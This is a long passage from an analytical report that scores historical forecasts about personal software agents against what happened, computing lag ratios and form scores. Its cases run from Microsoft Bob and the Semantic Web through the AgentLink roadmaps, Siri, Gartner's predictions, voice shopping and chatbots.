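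### Bob, the Office Assistant and other promises

Many companies expected agents to have faces, like the cartoon helpers in Microsoft's Bob. One of Janca's respondents, quoted by Hermans, said that "people love having a social entity to help them with a task" and would already pay extra for one as simple as those in Bob. Hermans expected human-like interfaces to become available in 1998 or 1999 and many people to start using them around 2001.

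Bob failed, but the Office Assistant arrived in 1996, ahead of that schedule. It reached a vast number of people because it came with Office, so on the loose reading the forecast for 2001 was right. In 2001, however, Microsoft released a version of Office with the assistant off by default. If the forecast requires large numbers of people to choose to work through an animated character, it is still unmet, and its ratio is at least 31 ÷ 6, or 5.2.

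Nwana and Ndumu found the paperclip annoying most of the time, but they argued that it also had a more basic problem. They thought a program that studies the user is hardly worth having for a simple task. For a complicated task, such as learning unfamiliar software, the program needs a deep understanding of both the task and the user, and nobody could build such a program in 1999. Language models have weakened the second part of this argument, since they can explain complicated software to a beginner. The first part still applies when a program offers help with something the user already knows how to do, such as writing a letter.

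AT&T's "You Will" television advertisements of 1993 and 1994 asked viewers whether they had ever done various futuristic things, then promised that they would and that AT&T would make it possible. One of these things was having an assistant who lived in the computer. The advertisement set no deadline. The prediction gets full marks for the task, 0.5 for form, and none for the business arrangement, because the assistants of 2026 come from companies such as Meta and OpenAI.

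Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, predicted a "wallet PC" in *The Road Ahead*, published in November 1995. This pocket computer would handle messages, schedules and photographs and give its owner directions. Quartz ranks the prediction among the most accurate of the period. Apple's iPhone appeared 12 years after the book. But Gates was describing a device that people would operate themselves, so his prediction does not count as a forecast about agents. Agents could not shop from an iPhone until nearly two decades after its release.

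In the same book, Gates described an agent as something like a filter with a personality, which would take some initiative and help its owner find information. He gave no firm date. Today's agents find information, so the prediction gets full marks for the task. They converse but seldom have much personality, so it gets half marks for the interface and a form score of 0.75.

### The scores

The table gives both scores, as strict / loose, when the strict and loose forms of a forecast score differently. The forecasts from Janca's panel are related, so several of their misses are not independent.

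| Forecast | Years allowed | Lag ratio, strict | Lag ratio, loose | Form score | Parts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovum 1994: $2.6 billion market in 2000 | 6 | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | none | 0 |
| AT&T 1994: agent network open by summer | under 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 1 | 4 |
| AT&T 1994: agents that buy for subscribers | under 1 | about 32 | 1 | 0.25 / 0.13 | 4 |
| Janca 1995: a quarter of users find agents helpful | 2 | at least 15.5 | 1 or less | none | 0 |
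| Janca 1995: a quarter let agents find products | 5 | at least 6.2 | about 1 | 1 / 0.5 | 1 |
| Janca 1995: a tenth consider security and privacy solved | 5 | at least 6.2 | unknown | none | 0 |
| Janca 1995: complete security of personal information | 25 | at least 1.2 | at least 1.2 | none | 0 |
| Janca 1995, via Hermans: human-like interfaces in wide use | 6 | at least 5.2 | 1 or less | 0.5 / 1 | 1 |
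| Hermans 1996: search as good as a research librarian | 2 | 14.5 | 1 or less | 1 / 0.5 | 1 |
| Hermans 1996: any request in normal language | 4 | 6.5 | 1 or less | 1 / 0.5 | 1 |
| Hermans 1996: agents generate more traffic than people | 4 | at least 7.5 | late, year uncertain | none | 0 |
| White 1996: marketplace of travelling agents | no date | none | none | 0.5 | 4 |
| AT&T 1993–94: an assistant in the computer | no date | none | none | 0.5 | 2 |
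| Gates 1995: a filter with a personality | no date | none | none | 0.75 | 2 |

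## Forecasts of the 2000s: the Semantic Web and the agent research programmes

Telescript needed every shop on an agent's route to run special software, and few did. The Semantic Web, the best-known agent proposal of the 2000s, required businesses only to add machine-readable labels to their ordinary websites so that anybody's agent could use them. The European Commission and DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for much of the work on agents in that decade, and the researchers they supported made several forecasts with target dates.

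### An appointment for physiotherapy

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), an article in Scientific American, introduced the idea with a story. Lucy calls her brother Pete from a doctor's office to say their mother needs regular physiotherapy. Lucy's agent finds clinics within 20 miles of their mother's home that her insurance covers and that trusted services rate highly. It then compares the clinics' free appointments with Lucy's and Pete's calendars.

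Pete rejects the first plan because the hospital is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour. His agent searches again with stricter preferences, using the information Lucy's agent has already sorted. The second plan has a closer clinic and earlier times, but it comes with two warnings: Pete must move a few minor appointments, and the insurer's list does not show the clinic under physical therapists, although the agent has confirmed the cover by other means. Lucy and Pete both accept.

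Each step depended on somebody else having done some work beforehand:

| Step | What it needed |
|---|---|
| Get the prescribed treatment | An agent at the doctor's office that uses the same terms as Lucy's |
| Find clinics that the insurance covers | A directory where services advertise what they do, and a finder service willing to search for a fee |
| Check the ratings | Digital signatures to show that the ratings are genuine |
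| Match the appointment times | Clinic pages with labels for who works when and for the date format of the booking form |
| Share the results with Pete's agent | Access certificates and a common vocabulary |
| Justify the clinic missing from the list | A proof in a logical language that another program can check |

The labels were short statements, each with something like a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Dr. Hartman works at this clinic". Each part had its own web address, which fixed its meaning. Berners-Lee and colleagues illustrated the need for this with the example of a company that hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The clowns' agency copies the customers' addresses without knowing that they are billing addresses, many of them post office boxes, so the clowns end up entertaining postal workers. With separate web addresses for "billing address" and "street address",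 a program would not confuse the two.

Different businesses would choose different terms. The remedy was the ontology, a published file that defines terms and the relations between them. An ontology might record that one site's "zip code" means the same as another's "postal code", or that every address in Ithaca is in New York State. A program could then draw conclusions that no single page contained.

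The proposal put most of the intelligence into the web pages. Berners-Lee and colleagues wrote that an agent would know a doctor's working days without artificial intelligence like that in science fiction films, because the clinic's office manager would have entered them with off-the-shelf software. The proposal therefore relied on millions of office managers entering such data. Many other agent forecasts also assumed that other people would supply the data agents needed.

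The story has no date, and the article predicts "significant new functionality" only "in the near future", so there is no lag ratio. The form score is 0.63. The forecast gets full marks for the interface, because Lucy uses a handheld device and approves the plan before anything is final. It also gets full marks for the task, because the agents of 2026 can compare providers, consult a calendar and prepare a booking. It gets no marks for the method, because these agents mostly read the same pages that people read. It gets half marks for the business arrangement, because some companies now open their services to agents, but few clinics have an agent that could negotiate with Lucy's.

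### Hendler's forecast

James Hendler, who was also responsible for agent research at DARPA, came closer to naming a date. In *Agents and the Semantic Web* (2001), he predicted that "in the next few years" virtually every company, university, government agency and interest group would want its web pages linked to ontologies. If "few" means five, this should have happened by 2006.

Read strictly, as requiring ontologies that agents can reason with, the prediction is still unmet, and its lag ratio is at least 5. Read loosely, it came true late, with a ratio above 2. In 2011 the main search engines agreed on a common set of labels for things such as prices and opening hours, and many website owners began adding them to improve their search listings.

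Hendler recognised the main obstacle, which was that people would not label their pages until useful tools existed, and nobody would build the tools until there were labelled pages. DARPA was paying researchers to produce some of both. Hendler also hoped that people could label pages without extra effort, as a by-product of ordinary work. For example, a program for making slides could attach the right labels to its stock picture of a cow, although he admitted that the picture might stand for something else, such as a school mascot.

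He also suggested that a shop's website should publish a map of its ordering process, from the first form to the completed sale. A visiting agent could then work out in advance what information it would need and ask its owner for anything missing. At many shops, Muse still finds out what information it needs by going through the checkout.

Hendler wrote the paper partly to answer a speaker who had called web agents a "science fiction vision" and said they were far from real. Hendler thought this "far too pessimistic". The speaker was closer to the truth, since ordinary people waited about another 24 years for an agent that could do complex errands on the web.

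Others in the field could see how the story might go wrong. The original story opens with Pete's phone turning down every nearby device that has a volume control. In *The Semantic Web Might Work This Way Too!*, a 2004 parody posted to a mailing list of the web's standards body, the phone also turns itself down because its maker's rules were too imprecise, so Pete thinks nobody is on the line.

By 2006 some commentators had called the Semantic Web a failure. Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall replied that agents could flourish only once standards were well established, and that the standards had progressed steadily for five years. They expected the Semantic Web to spread from scientists who were already using ontologies, as the original web had spread from particle physics. Their defence was reasonable at the time, but the agents that eventually reached the public did not depend on those standards.

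### The AgentLink roadmaps

AgentLink was a network of universities and companies that the European Commission funded to promote agent research. Its first roadmap, by Luck, McBurney and Preist (2003), in *Agent Technology*, divided the development of systems with many agents into four phases:

- **2000–2002:** closed systems, with one team designing all the agents for one company.
- **2003–2005:** systems that cross company boundaries, still with one design team.
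- **2006–2008:** open systems in particular fields, such as electronic commerce, that any agent can join if it meets published standards.
- **2009 onwards:** open systems across many fields, whose agents learn how to behave after joining and develop their own languages.

Luck and colleagues called these predictions bold and said that the dates marked the beginning of development, not full take-up.

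*Agent Technology* (Luck, McBurney and colleagues, 2005), the successor to the first roadmap, kept the four phases but replaced the years with "current", "short-term", "medium-term" and "long-term". Under "current" it again described closed systems built by one team, and added that this was "still largely true". By the first roadmap's dates, the second phase should have been ending, so the forecast had slipped by a whole phase in less than three years.

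The second roadmap also stated that it was "not intended as a prediction of the future". But Michael Luck, its lead editor, had earlier said in a University of Southampton announcement that one goal of an interim version was "to predict the future of agent technologies".

The 2003 roadmap predicted its third phase by 2008. On a loose reading, the phase arrived on time, because trading programs from competing firms were already dealing with one another on electronic stock exchanges under published rules. A strict reading requires a market that a person's own agent can join in the same way. Muse usually enters a shop as if it were a human customer, so on this reading the phase has not yet arrived, and the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 4.6.

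The fourth phase was due to begin in 2009. Language-model agents can work out how to use a website they have never visited, which satisfies the loose reading and gives a ratio of 3.7. They have not developed common languages by interacting with one another, so the strict reading gives a ratio of at least 3.8, unusually close to the loose one.

The same roadmap contains a forecast closer to personal errands. In 2003, information-gathering agents existed mainly in laboratories, and Luck and colleagues thought these agents would probably come into wide use over the next ten years. On the loose reading, news alerts fulfilled this forecast well before 2013. Ordinary people could first hand over real research to an agent in about 2025, which gives a strict ratio of 2.2. This is one of the lower strict ratios in this record, mainly because the deadline was generous, as it was in Downes's forecast.

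### Tom's holiday and Franco's saxophone

The 2003 roadmap ends with several stories, including one about Tom, who wants to drive across the United States with his family. He leases an agent from a provider that has no connection with the travel trade. The agent finds flights, notices that buying a used camper van and reselling it might be cheaper than hiring one, and warns Tom which attractions may fill up. It commits to nothing without his consent. On the flight home, it asks the family for criticism so it can update their profile.

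This undated story gets full marks for the task, the interface and the business arrangement, since people can now subscribe to a general agent and reach it from a phone. It gets half marks for the method, because current agents rely more on general training than on a profile built up this way. Its form score is 0.88, the highest so far for any four-part description of an agent. Tom's story is less specific than Lucy's about how the agent works, so it had fewer details that could prove wrong.

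In a darker story, set partly in the early 2020s, a saxophonist named Franco is waiting for an important music agent, who sends him a message saying "I want your sax!" The music agent's software changes "sax" to "sex". Franco's software agent mistakes the message for sexual spam and automatically replies with an insult, which ends Franco's career. The story was a warning about bad engineering, so it is not scored as a forecast, but it describes a real danger of letting software agents answer mail unsupervised.

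### A panel that expected success by 2010

For the 2005 roadmap, AgentLink ran a Delphi study with 23 participants. Five were senior academics and 18 came from industry, including seven from small companies that specialized in agents. Participants saw the average answers and one another's reasons, and could then reconsider their own answers.

On average, the participants expected limited but identifiable use in more general applications by 2006. They expected revenue to cover research and development costs by 2009 and use to become mainstream by 2010. They were "extremely confident" that the major software companies would have agent technology in their supply-chain products by 2010. Luck and colleagues thought the date for mainstream use was optimistic except in limited fields.

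They also used an adoption curve to predict that 12% of organizations that developed software would use agent technology by 2010, and that adoption would grow fastest in mid-2014. They based the curve on object-oriented programming, which had grown fastest in 1997, some 35 years after its start. They assumed that agents had started in 1985, would spread at the same rate, and would level off at 35% of organizations, compared with 75% for object-oriented programming.

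Basing the curve on the history of an earlier technology was sensible, and it gave a much slower rise than most forecasts of the period. But the curve gives little independent support to the panel, because Luck and colleagues called the two consistent on the grounds that 12% could reasonably count as mainstream, a threshold they chose themselves.

The forecast for 2010 was right on the loose reading. Luck and colleagues counted automatic bidding on auction sites and systems that track a seller's reputation, whether or not anyone called them agents. On the strict reading, the ratio is about 4, because software developers began delegating work to agents on this scale in about 2025. Even that ratio is generous to the forecast, because those agents write code for their users, whereas the panel had in mind products built from many cooperating agents.

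The 2005 roadmap also reports a 2004 forecast by the market research company Gartner, which thought the Semantic Web was at the "peak of inflated expectations", had reached less than 1% of its potential market, and would take up to ten years to mature. Search companies were using large collections of linked facts by 2014, so the forecast held on the loose reading. A web that agents in general can interpret has not arrived, so on the strict reading the ratio of actual to forecast time is at least 2.2.

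### Where were all the agents?

In *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* (2007), written six years after his own optimistic forecast, Hendler asked what had gone wrong, observing that there had been much research and talk but few real-world implementations. Peter McBurney and Michael Luck, two of the AgentLink editors, replied in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* (2007) that agent technologies were pervasive.

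Their 2005 roadmap contained good evidence for this. Three insurance companies used agents to exchange details of car accidents across borders. This cut the time needed to identify a client and a claim from six months to two minutes, and saved one of the companies the work of three people. In another system, designed for the delivery company DHL, agents representing trucks bid against one another for loads. These were working products, and their customers had no reason to know that agents were involved.

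They were also tools for companies. The closest match to Lucy's errand was a trial at a doctors' practice in Tayside, Scotland, where patients could book appointments and arrange repeat prescriptions by text message. The system was useful, but patients still had to make each request themselves, one at a time, and it served the practice as much as the patient.

The reply also depends on a very broad definition. *Computing as Interaction*, by Luck and McBurney, defines agents as the entities that provide or consume services in a large computer system. By that standard, the program that checks a credit card is an agent, and agents were everywhere in 2007. Luck and McBurney were right too on this loose reading, but wrong on the strict one, because almost nobody could hand a personal errand to a program and let it choose the steps.

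Their argument is also hard to test because, if both visible and invisible agents count as success, nothing could count as failure. One member of the Delphi panel had said that successful products would not appear to contain agents. The 2003 roadmap similarly treats the disappearance of the word "agent" from companies' marketing as a sign of maturity.

*I'm Squinting… But No Agents So Far*, a blog post from March 2007, when Hendler was already asking his question, set a stricter test. An agent had to book a dental appointment every six months, check both calendars, and move the appointment if something important came up. A program that kept repeating a Google search would not qualify, because that was only a scheduled job. The post attributed the lack of agents to the vagueness of real life. One adult could explain the dentist request to another with a question or two, but nobody could yet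 give a computer such a loose description. That diagnosis has held up well, since language models added the ability to understand loose descriptions.

### CALO and the start of Siri

DARPA funded one of the largest attempts to build a personal software agent. CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) ran from 2003 to 2008. SRI International, a research institute in California, led about 300 researchers at more than 20 universities and companies. They wanted an office assistant that would organize its user's information, prepare documents, handle messages, keep track of tasks and schedule meetings. It was supposed to improve by learning as it worked, without anyone reprogramming it.

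The yearly evaluation focused on how much CALO had learned from its users. After people had worked with it for a while, evaluators gave it a test about their work and compared its score with that of a version that had not learned from them. CALO was tested more carefully than most agents of the period, but a higher score did not prove that it saved anyone time. Whether Carnegie Mellon's calendar agent saved time had also been an open question in the 1990s.

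SRI spun off part of this work in 2007 as a company called Siri. Its founders included Adam Cheyer, who had been a leading engineer on CALO, and Tom Gruber, whose definition of an ontology Hendler had quoted in 2001. Siri's iPhone app appeared in February 2010, and Apple bought the company two months later.

The app could reserve a restaurant table or order a taxi from a spoken request. It connected to a limited number of web services that already accepted requests from other programs, so it didn't have to wait for every restaurant to label its pages. But it gave up much of CALO's ambition to learn a person's working life over months, and mostly handled one request at a time. CALO has no lag ratio because it was a research programme with no public date for a product.

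### The scores

Form scores are strict / loose where the two differ.

| Forecast | Years allowed | Lag ratio, strict | Lag ratio, loose | Form score | Parts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berners-Lee and colleagues 2001: agents arrange appointments | no date | none | none | 0.63 | 4 |
| Hendler 2001: nearly every organization wants ontologies | about 5 | at least 5 | above 2 | none | 0 |
| Luck and colleagues 2003: information agents in wide use | 10 | 2.2 | 1 or less | 1 / 0.5 | 1 |
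| Luck and colleagues 2003: open systems in single fields | 5 | at least 4.6 | 1 or less | none | 0 |
| Luck and colleagues 2003: open systems across fields | 6 | at least 3.8 | 3.7 | none | 0 |
| Luck and colleagues 2003: Tom's travel agent | no date | none | none | 0.88 | 4 |
| Gartner 2004, via Luck and colleagues: a mature Semantic Web | 10 | at least 2.2 | 1 or less | none | 0 |
| AgentLink panel 2005, via Luck and colleagues: mainstream use | 5 | about 4 | 1 or less | none | 0 |

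### Looking back in 2020 and 2025

Thirteen years after McBurney and Luck's reply, Dignum and Dignum (2020) sided with Hendler. In *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!*, they wrote that agents "have not delivered on their promise" in electronic commerce, web services, games and social simulation. They had worked on agents for more than 25 years, and Frank Dignum had contributed to the 2003 roadmap. They found very few real applications and said that work on open systems had never got beyond proofs of concept.

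Dignum and Dignum gave two main causes. First, no agent platform existed that outsiders could easily use, whereas anyone could download deep learning software and start solving problems. Second, the standard theories left out essential parts of the problems. Many researchers designed agents around beliefs, desires and intentions, which seemed ideal for video game characters, but the theory covered what a character should want and plan, not how to move its body.

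Dignum and Dignum still thought that artificial intelligence needed agents. Their example was an 87-year-old with heart problems deciding whether to have chemotherapy, which might add a year of life but make that year much worse. They argued that there is too little data to settle such a case by matching patterns, and that a system would have to learn through conversation what the patient values. Within a few years, pattern-matching systems trained on enormous amounts of text could hold such a conversation, though the advice these systems give is not necessarily right. The platform that Dignum and Dignum had found missing came from the branch of research they had contrasted with their own.

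Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web*, read the same history more favourably, arguing that language-model agents are "effectively realizing the Semantic Web's vision through alternative means". They blame the first attempt's failure on its reliance on formal logic, its agents' inability to process ordinary language, and shifting priorities in industry.

One problem with the logic was that OWL, the standard language for ontologies, does not treat a missing fact as false. Suppose a clinic's page lists a doctor on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. An ordinary database program would infer that she is away on Tuesdays, while a program using OWL could infer nothing about Tuesdays unless the page also stated that the list was complete. The Softbot's designers had faced the same problem with air fares in 1995.

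Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also counted publications. Google Scholar returned 463 results for "software agents" from 1990 to 1994, 15,700 from 2000 to 2004, and 16,700 from 2005 to 2009. Research was therefore near its peak when Hendler asked where the agents were. These counts measure how much people wrote about agents, which for most of the period was largely unrelated to how many people could use one.

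Their claim of a revival is convincing for the errand but much less so for the method. A language model can often tell from the surrounding text whether an address is for bills or deliveries, so the page's owner need not label it. However, Pete's agent could show him exactly how it had established that the insurance covered the clinic, in a form that another program could verify. A language model can also write an explanation, but the explanation may be false or may not match how the model reached its answer. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen suggest combining language models with structured data partly for this reason.

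## Forecasts for voice assistants and chatbots, 2011 to 2022

Apple built Siri, an offshoot of DARPA's CALO project, into the iPhone in October 2011. Amazon began selling the Echo, a speaker with its assistant Alexa, in November 2014. Within a decade hundreds of millions of people had a voice assistant at home or on their phones, far more than Telescript or the Semantic Web ever reached. Most of them used it to set timers, play music and check the weather.

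### How Siri and Alexa worked

Both assistants turned a spoken request into one command from a fixed list. Suppose someone says, "Alexa, order more paper towels":

1. The speaker detects the word "Alexa" and sends the recording to Amazon's computers.
2. A speech recognizer converts the recording into text.
3. A second program compares the text with a list of intents, the kinds of request that Amazon's engineers have prepared for, and picks the likeliest one. Here it is reordering a product.
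4. The program fills in the details that this intent requires. The product is "paper towels". If something essential is missing, Alexa asks for it.
5. Code that an engineer wrote for this one intent looks up the customer's past orders, proposes a product and a price, and places the order if the customer says yes.

Speech recognition improved quickly. The venture capitalist Mary Meeker put its accuracy at about 95% in her 2017 report on internet trends, according to CNN's *Hey Siri -- will I even need to type search terms* (2017). The main limit on assistants was their list of intents. If nobody had written an intent for a request, the user got a web search or an apology. Each outside service also needed its own connection. Amazon let other companies add intents from 2015, in packages called skills, and Apple opened Siri to outside developers in 2016 for a few tasks such as booking a ride.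 To use a skill, owners usually had to know it existed and say its name.

The assistants also could not plan. An assistant with one intent for trains and another for calendars could not find a later train and move a lunch that clashed with it, unless a programmer had foreseen that combination. The Softbot of 1995 could at least work out its own sequence of steps.

In Mumbrella's *The evolution of search marketing*, Microsoft's Christi Olson gave a typical picture of what assistants were supposed to become. A hungry person at 11pm says "Cortana, I want a pizza" to Microsoft's assistant, which orders the usual large supreme with no onion and extra olives. The user delegates the whole purchase, but an assistant with fixed intents could complete it only if somebody had already connected the pizzeria and saved the order, address and card. If the pizzeria was closed, the assistant had no way to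 find another.

### Gartner's percentages

Gartner published ten predictions for the technology industry every October. Gartner (2014) expected "mobile digital assistants" to do more than $2 billion of online shopping a year without human help by the end of 2016. It expected them to start with groceries and, by then, to easily arrange an anniversary evening with a film, dinner and a car.

Gartner reached its $2 billion total by assuming that 2.5% of mobile users would each trust an assistant with $50 a year. That implies 40 million people out of 1.6 billion mobile users. The number of mobile users was realistic, but the 2.5% was a guess about how many people would trust a service that nobody yet offered.

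Gartner (2015) repeated the forecast in January but acknowledged that Siri, Google Now and Cortana did not yet buy anything on their own. Ten days before the deadline, Gartner (2016) wrote that assistants were doing "simple tasks such as setting the alarm" and that completing a transaction would come "in the near future", without mentioning the $2 billion. No published figure shows that agents have reached that total since, and for Muse to reach it, its 11 million account holders would each have to spend about $180 a year through it. The strict lag ratio is therefore at least 6. Agents on a phone can now shop, but their owners approve each purchase, so the form score is 0.75.

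In October 2015, Gartner (2015) predicted that by 2020 smart agents would "facilitate" 40% of mobile interactions and that a "postapp era" would begin to dominate. Gartner expected the agents to learn about their owners, predict their needs and eventually act for them. Two months later, Michigan Public (2015) carried a review in which journalists checked their earlier ideas. One, who had reported in early 2014 that anticipatory computing was the next wave, admitted that it "still hasn't become mainstream".

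In a December 2016 release, Gartner made a smaller forecast, that 20% of smartphone interactions would go through assistants by 2019. Its evidence was a survey of 3,021 people in the United States, Britain and China, in which 42% of Americans and 32% of Britons had used an assistant in the previous three months. Gartner also reported that 54% of "respondents" in those two countries had used Siri, but this must mean 54% of assistant users, since at most 42% of respondents in either country had used any assistant. If the 37% who used an assistant daily are also a share of assistant users, daily users were only about one in seven of everyone surveyed. Most of them would have needed to make dozens of requests a day to produce a fifth of all smartphone interactions.

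Nobody publishes a count of interactions, but both forecasts clearly failed if an assistant has to handle the request. The ratios are at least 2.2 for the 40% forecast and at least 3.3 for the 20% forecast. But "facilitate" could cover keyboards that suggest the next word and feeds that rank posts, which also use neural networks to predict what people want. On that loose reading, the 40% forecast came true on time.

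Gartner (2016) predicted in October 2016 that people would conduct 30% of web browsing sessions without a screen by 2020, because they could talk to a speaker while cooking or driving. Someone who looks at the web on a screen 20 times a day would also need nearly nine spoken sessions to reach 30%, and speaker owners would need even more to make up for people without one. The interface arrived as Gartner described, but the share did not reach 30%, so the ratio is at least 2.5.

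The best-known version of this forecast was that by 2020 most people would be having "more conversations with bots than with their spouse." It appears in TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you'll talk more to machines than a spouse*, a report on the symposium where Gartner presented the list. Gartner's own release omits the line about spouses and has the forecast about screenless sessions in the same position, so the line was probably a livelier way to present the same idea. The forecast is hard to score because Gartner did not define a conversation, and an adult with no spouse would meet the condition after talking to a bot once. For married people, it still has not come true in any ordinary sense of the words.

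Two more of Gartner's forecasts cannot be checked against any public count. One was that 20% of brands would abandon their mobile apps by 2019. The other, made in January 2016, was that smart machines would make 5% of online purchases in China by 2020 (Gartner, 2016).

### Half of all searches

Marketers repeatedly claimed that half of all searches would be voice searches by 2020, but nobody seems to have originally made that forecast. The claim comes from a remark by Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, in San Francisco in September 2014. VentureBeat (2014) quoted Ng as expecting that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images".

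Ng had some grounds for this forecast, since one in ten Baidu queries already came by speech only two years after the feature appeared. Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019) traced the claim to an interview that Ng gave Fast Company in the same month. According to the interview, many Chinese people had first gone online with a phone and had never learned to search by typing. The forecast in the interview was also conditional on progress continuing at its current rate.

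The wording then changed in stages. In June 2016 Meeker included the forecast in her annual slides. infoDOCKET (2016) reported it as "in five years", which moved the deadline from 2019 to 2021, while Netimperative (2016) reported it as "by 2020". Both still included image searches, and Netimperative still named Ng. By November the forecast was circulating without image searches or Ng's name. A tweet reproduced by the marketing agency Edit credits comScore, an audience measurement company, with the line "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020".

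That version spread furthest. Bizibl's *Just say it* repeated it, and Microsoft's advertising arm was still crediting comScore with it in June 2019. Skunkworks (2017) listed it above a misquotation of Gartner's forecast that changed 30% of "web browsing sessions" to 30% of "searches". In January 2020 the search consultant Brodie Clark emailed comScore about it. The company replied that it had never published the prediction, and named Ng as the source. KommandoTech's *41 Voice Search Statistics You Need to Hear in 2026* still lists it first among its key statistics, and mentions only further down that people have misquoted it.

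The original forecast also appears to have failed, though Google does not publish the share of searches that people speak. On the company's Q4 earnings call in early 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that nearly one in six queries in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, used voice or images. Daily Tribune (2026) reported more than 25 billion searches a month with Google Lens, which searches from a picture, and about five trillion Google searches a year, so Lens accounts for about 6% of Google searches. Baidu's users may search by voice more often, but there is no recent figure to confirm this.

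Ng thought accuracy was the obstacle. In Marketing Mag's *Six key points for marketers from Mary Meeker’s 2016 Internet Trends report*, he expected an improvement from 95% to 99% to take people from barely using speech to using it all the time. Speech recognition did become very good, but people kept typing, perhaps because a spoken search is awkward on a train and a list of results is quicker to read than to hear. Forrester's *Voice Search Will Eventually Revolutionize Search Marketing* called the subject "incredibly over-hyped today" when the claim that half of all searches would be by voice was popular. Even if that claim had come true, it would have been little evidence of delegation, since a person who dictates a search still does everything else.

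### Shopping through Alexa

In February 2018 the consultancy OC&C predicted a boom in purchases through smart speakers. OC&C's *Voice shopping in the UK to be worth £3.5bn by 2022* (2018) forecast a rise from £0.2 billion to £3.5 billion. For the United States, *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* (2018) gives OC&C's forecast as a 22-fold increase, from $1.8 billion in 2017 to $40 billion by the end of 2022. OC&C expected the share of American households with a speaker to rise only about fourfold, from 13% to 55%, so spending per household with a speaker would also have to grow more than fivefold.

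The starting figure was shaky. OC&C found that 36% of speaker owners shopped with them, and that these shoppers spent $300 a year. With about 126 million American households,

**126 million × 13% × 36% × $300 ≈ $1.8 billion**

so the baseline appears to rest on what people told a survey. In August 2018, Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018) reported much lower numbers from the news site The Information. Only 2% of about 50 million Alexa speakers had made a purchase that year, and 90% of the people who tried it did not try again. One million buyers would have had to spend $1,800 each to reach $1.8 billion. The two sources are not strictly comparable, because the 2% covered only part of a year and a survey can count somebody who ordered batteries once. Amazon disputed the 2% without giving a figure of its own.

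Amazon's public statements were encouraging but hard to use. *Amazon Says Alexa Voice Shopping Tripled During 2018 Holiday Season* (Reisinger, 2018) reported growth from an undisclosed base. A Forrester survey cited in Adobe's *15 mind-blowing stats about voice assistants* (2020) found that 65% of smart speaker users used them to check the weather and 5% used them to order products.

By OC&C's deadline, Amazon was cutting staff, and Fortune (2022) reported that the division responsible for Alexa would bear the largest part of about 10,000 layoffs. *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Kanebridge News, explains how the losses grew. Amazon sold Echo speakers at or below cost and expected to earn the money back later. Its managers justified this with an internal measure called "downstream impact", which credited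 a device with its owner's later spending at Amazon. Two teams could claim the same revenue. For example, if a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Amazon Prime, both teams took credit for part of the subscription.

Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said that voice orders brought in no meaningful revenue, and another former employee recalled worrying that the company had hired 10,000 people and "built a smart timer". Amazon said that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but would not say how much or how often.

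Sun's *The Effect of Voice AI on Consumer Purchase and Search Behavior* found that customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba spent 19.5% more after adopting a voice device. They also looked at 13.6% more pages, so they were doing more of the shopping themselves.

Forty billion dollars would have been about 4% of American online retail sales in 2022, and Amazon would almost certainly have called that a triumph. The forecast is unmet, with a ratio of at least 2. Its form score is 1 because people did buy cheap household goods by voice, mostly from Amazon, as OC&C described, though they bought very little. If OC&C's estimate for 2017 was right, voice orders in the United States and Britain came to about $2 billion that year, which would satisfy Gartner's 2014 forecast on the loose reading, with a ratio of 1.5. The form score on that reading is only 0.25 because customers named the product themselves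 and spoke to a smart speaker instead of a phone.

### Bots in place of apps

In March 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told software developers that bots, programs that people use by sending them messages, were the new apps. Two weeks later Facebook opened its Messenger service to bots, and Mark Zuckerberg argued that nobody wanted to install a new app for every business. In its December release, Gartner took up the idea and predicted that users would chat with Cortana in Skype, and that Cortana would bring in another company's bot to book the hotel or flight.

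The precedent was WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. Gartner said it let 440 million users pay bills, hail cabs and order products. But users did much of this by tapping menus and small web pages, so WeChat was a better precedent for putting many apps inside one than for replacing apps with conversation.

Developers made more than 100,000 Messenger bots within about a year. Like Alexa, most understood only what somebody had prepared them for. In 2017 Facebook let developers replace the text box with menus, which turned a bot back into a small app. That October, Gartner (2017) still called chatbots "the face of AI" and said they could transform how apps were built.

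Nadella and Zuckerberg set no deadline, so their claims get only a form score. The claims get full marks for the task, because people can now order goods by conversation. They get none for the method, because the successful design is one general agent rather than a bot for each business. They get half marks for the interface, because people still use apps as well as conversation, and half for the business arrangement, because agents such as Muse work inside WhatsApp but mostly deal with shops through their websites. The form score is 0.5.

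Facebook had also tried a general assistant, M, which it began testing in August 2015 with a small group of Messenger users in California. M accepted almost any request, including buying gifts, booking restaurants and phoning a company's customer service. Software drafted replies where it could, and human contractors checked or corrected them, or did the whole job. Facebook hoped to train the software on the contractors' work so that M would rely on them less. A person familiar with M told Wired that it never got beyond 30% automation. Facebook closed it in January 2018 but kept a feature that suggested stickers and payments during chats.

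M let its users delegate real tasks ten years before the public could buy a service that did so. It was not a personal software agent, because human workers did most of the work, and every popular request increased the wage bill. But its testers asked for loosely worded errands when it could handle them, which shows that people would have accepted a different design from that of Siri and Alexa.

In May 2018 Google played recordings of its Duplex program phoning a hair salon and a restaurant and making bookings in a convincingly human voice. In a post the next month, the marketing agency Re:signal declared, "That's not the future. It's today." Google had trained Duplex for only a few kinds of call, such as booking a table or asking about holiday hours, and it could not hold a general conversation.

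A year later, Google told the New York Times that humans started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped into about 15% of the rest. Software therefore handled about 64% of calls alone (75% × 85%). This was a far better record than M's, though the task was far easier. Google also tried a version that filled in web forms for cinema tickets and rental cars, and shut it down in 2022.

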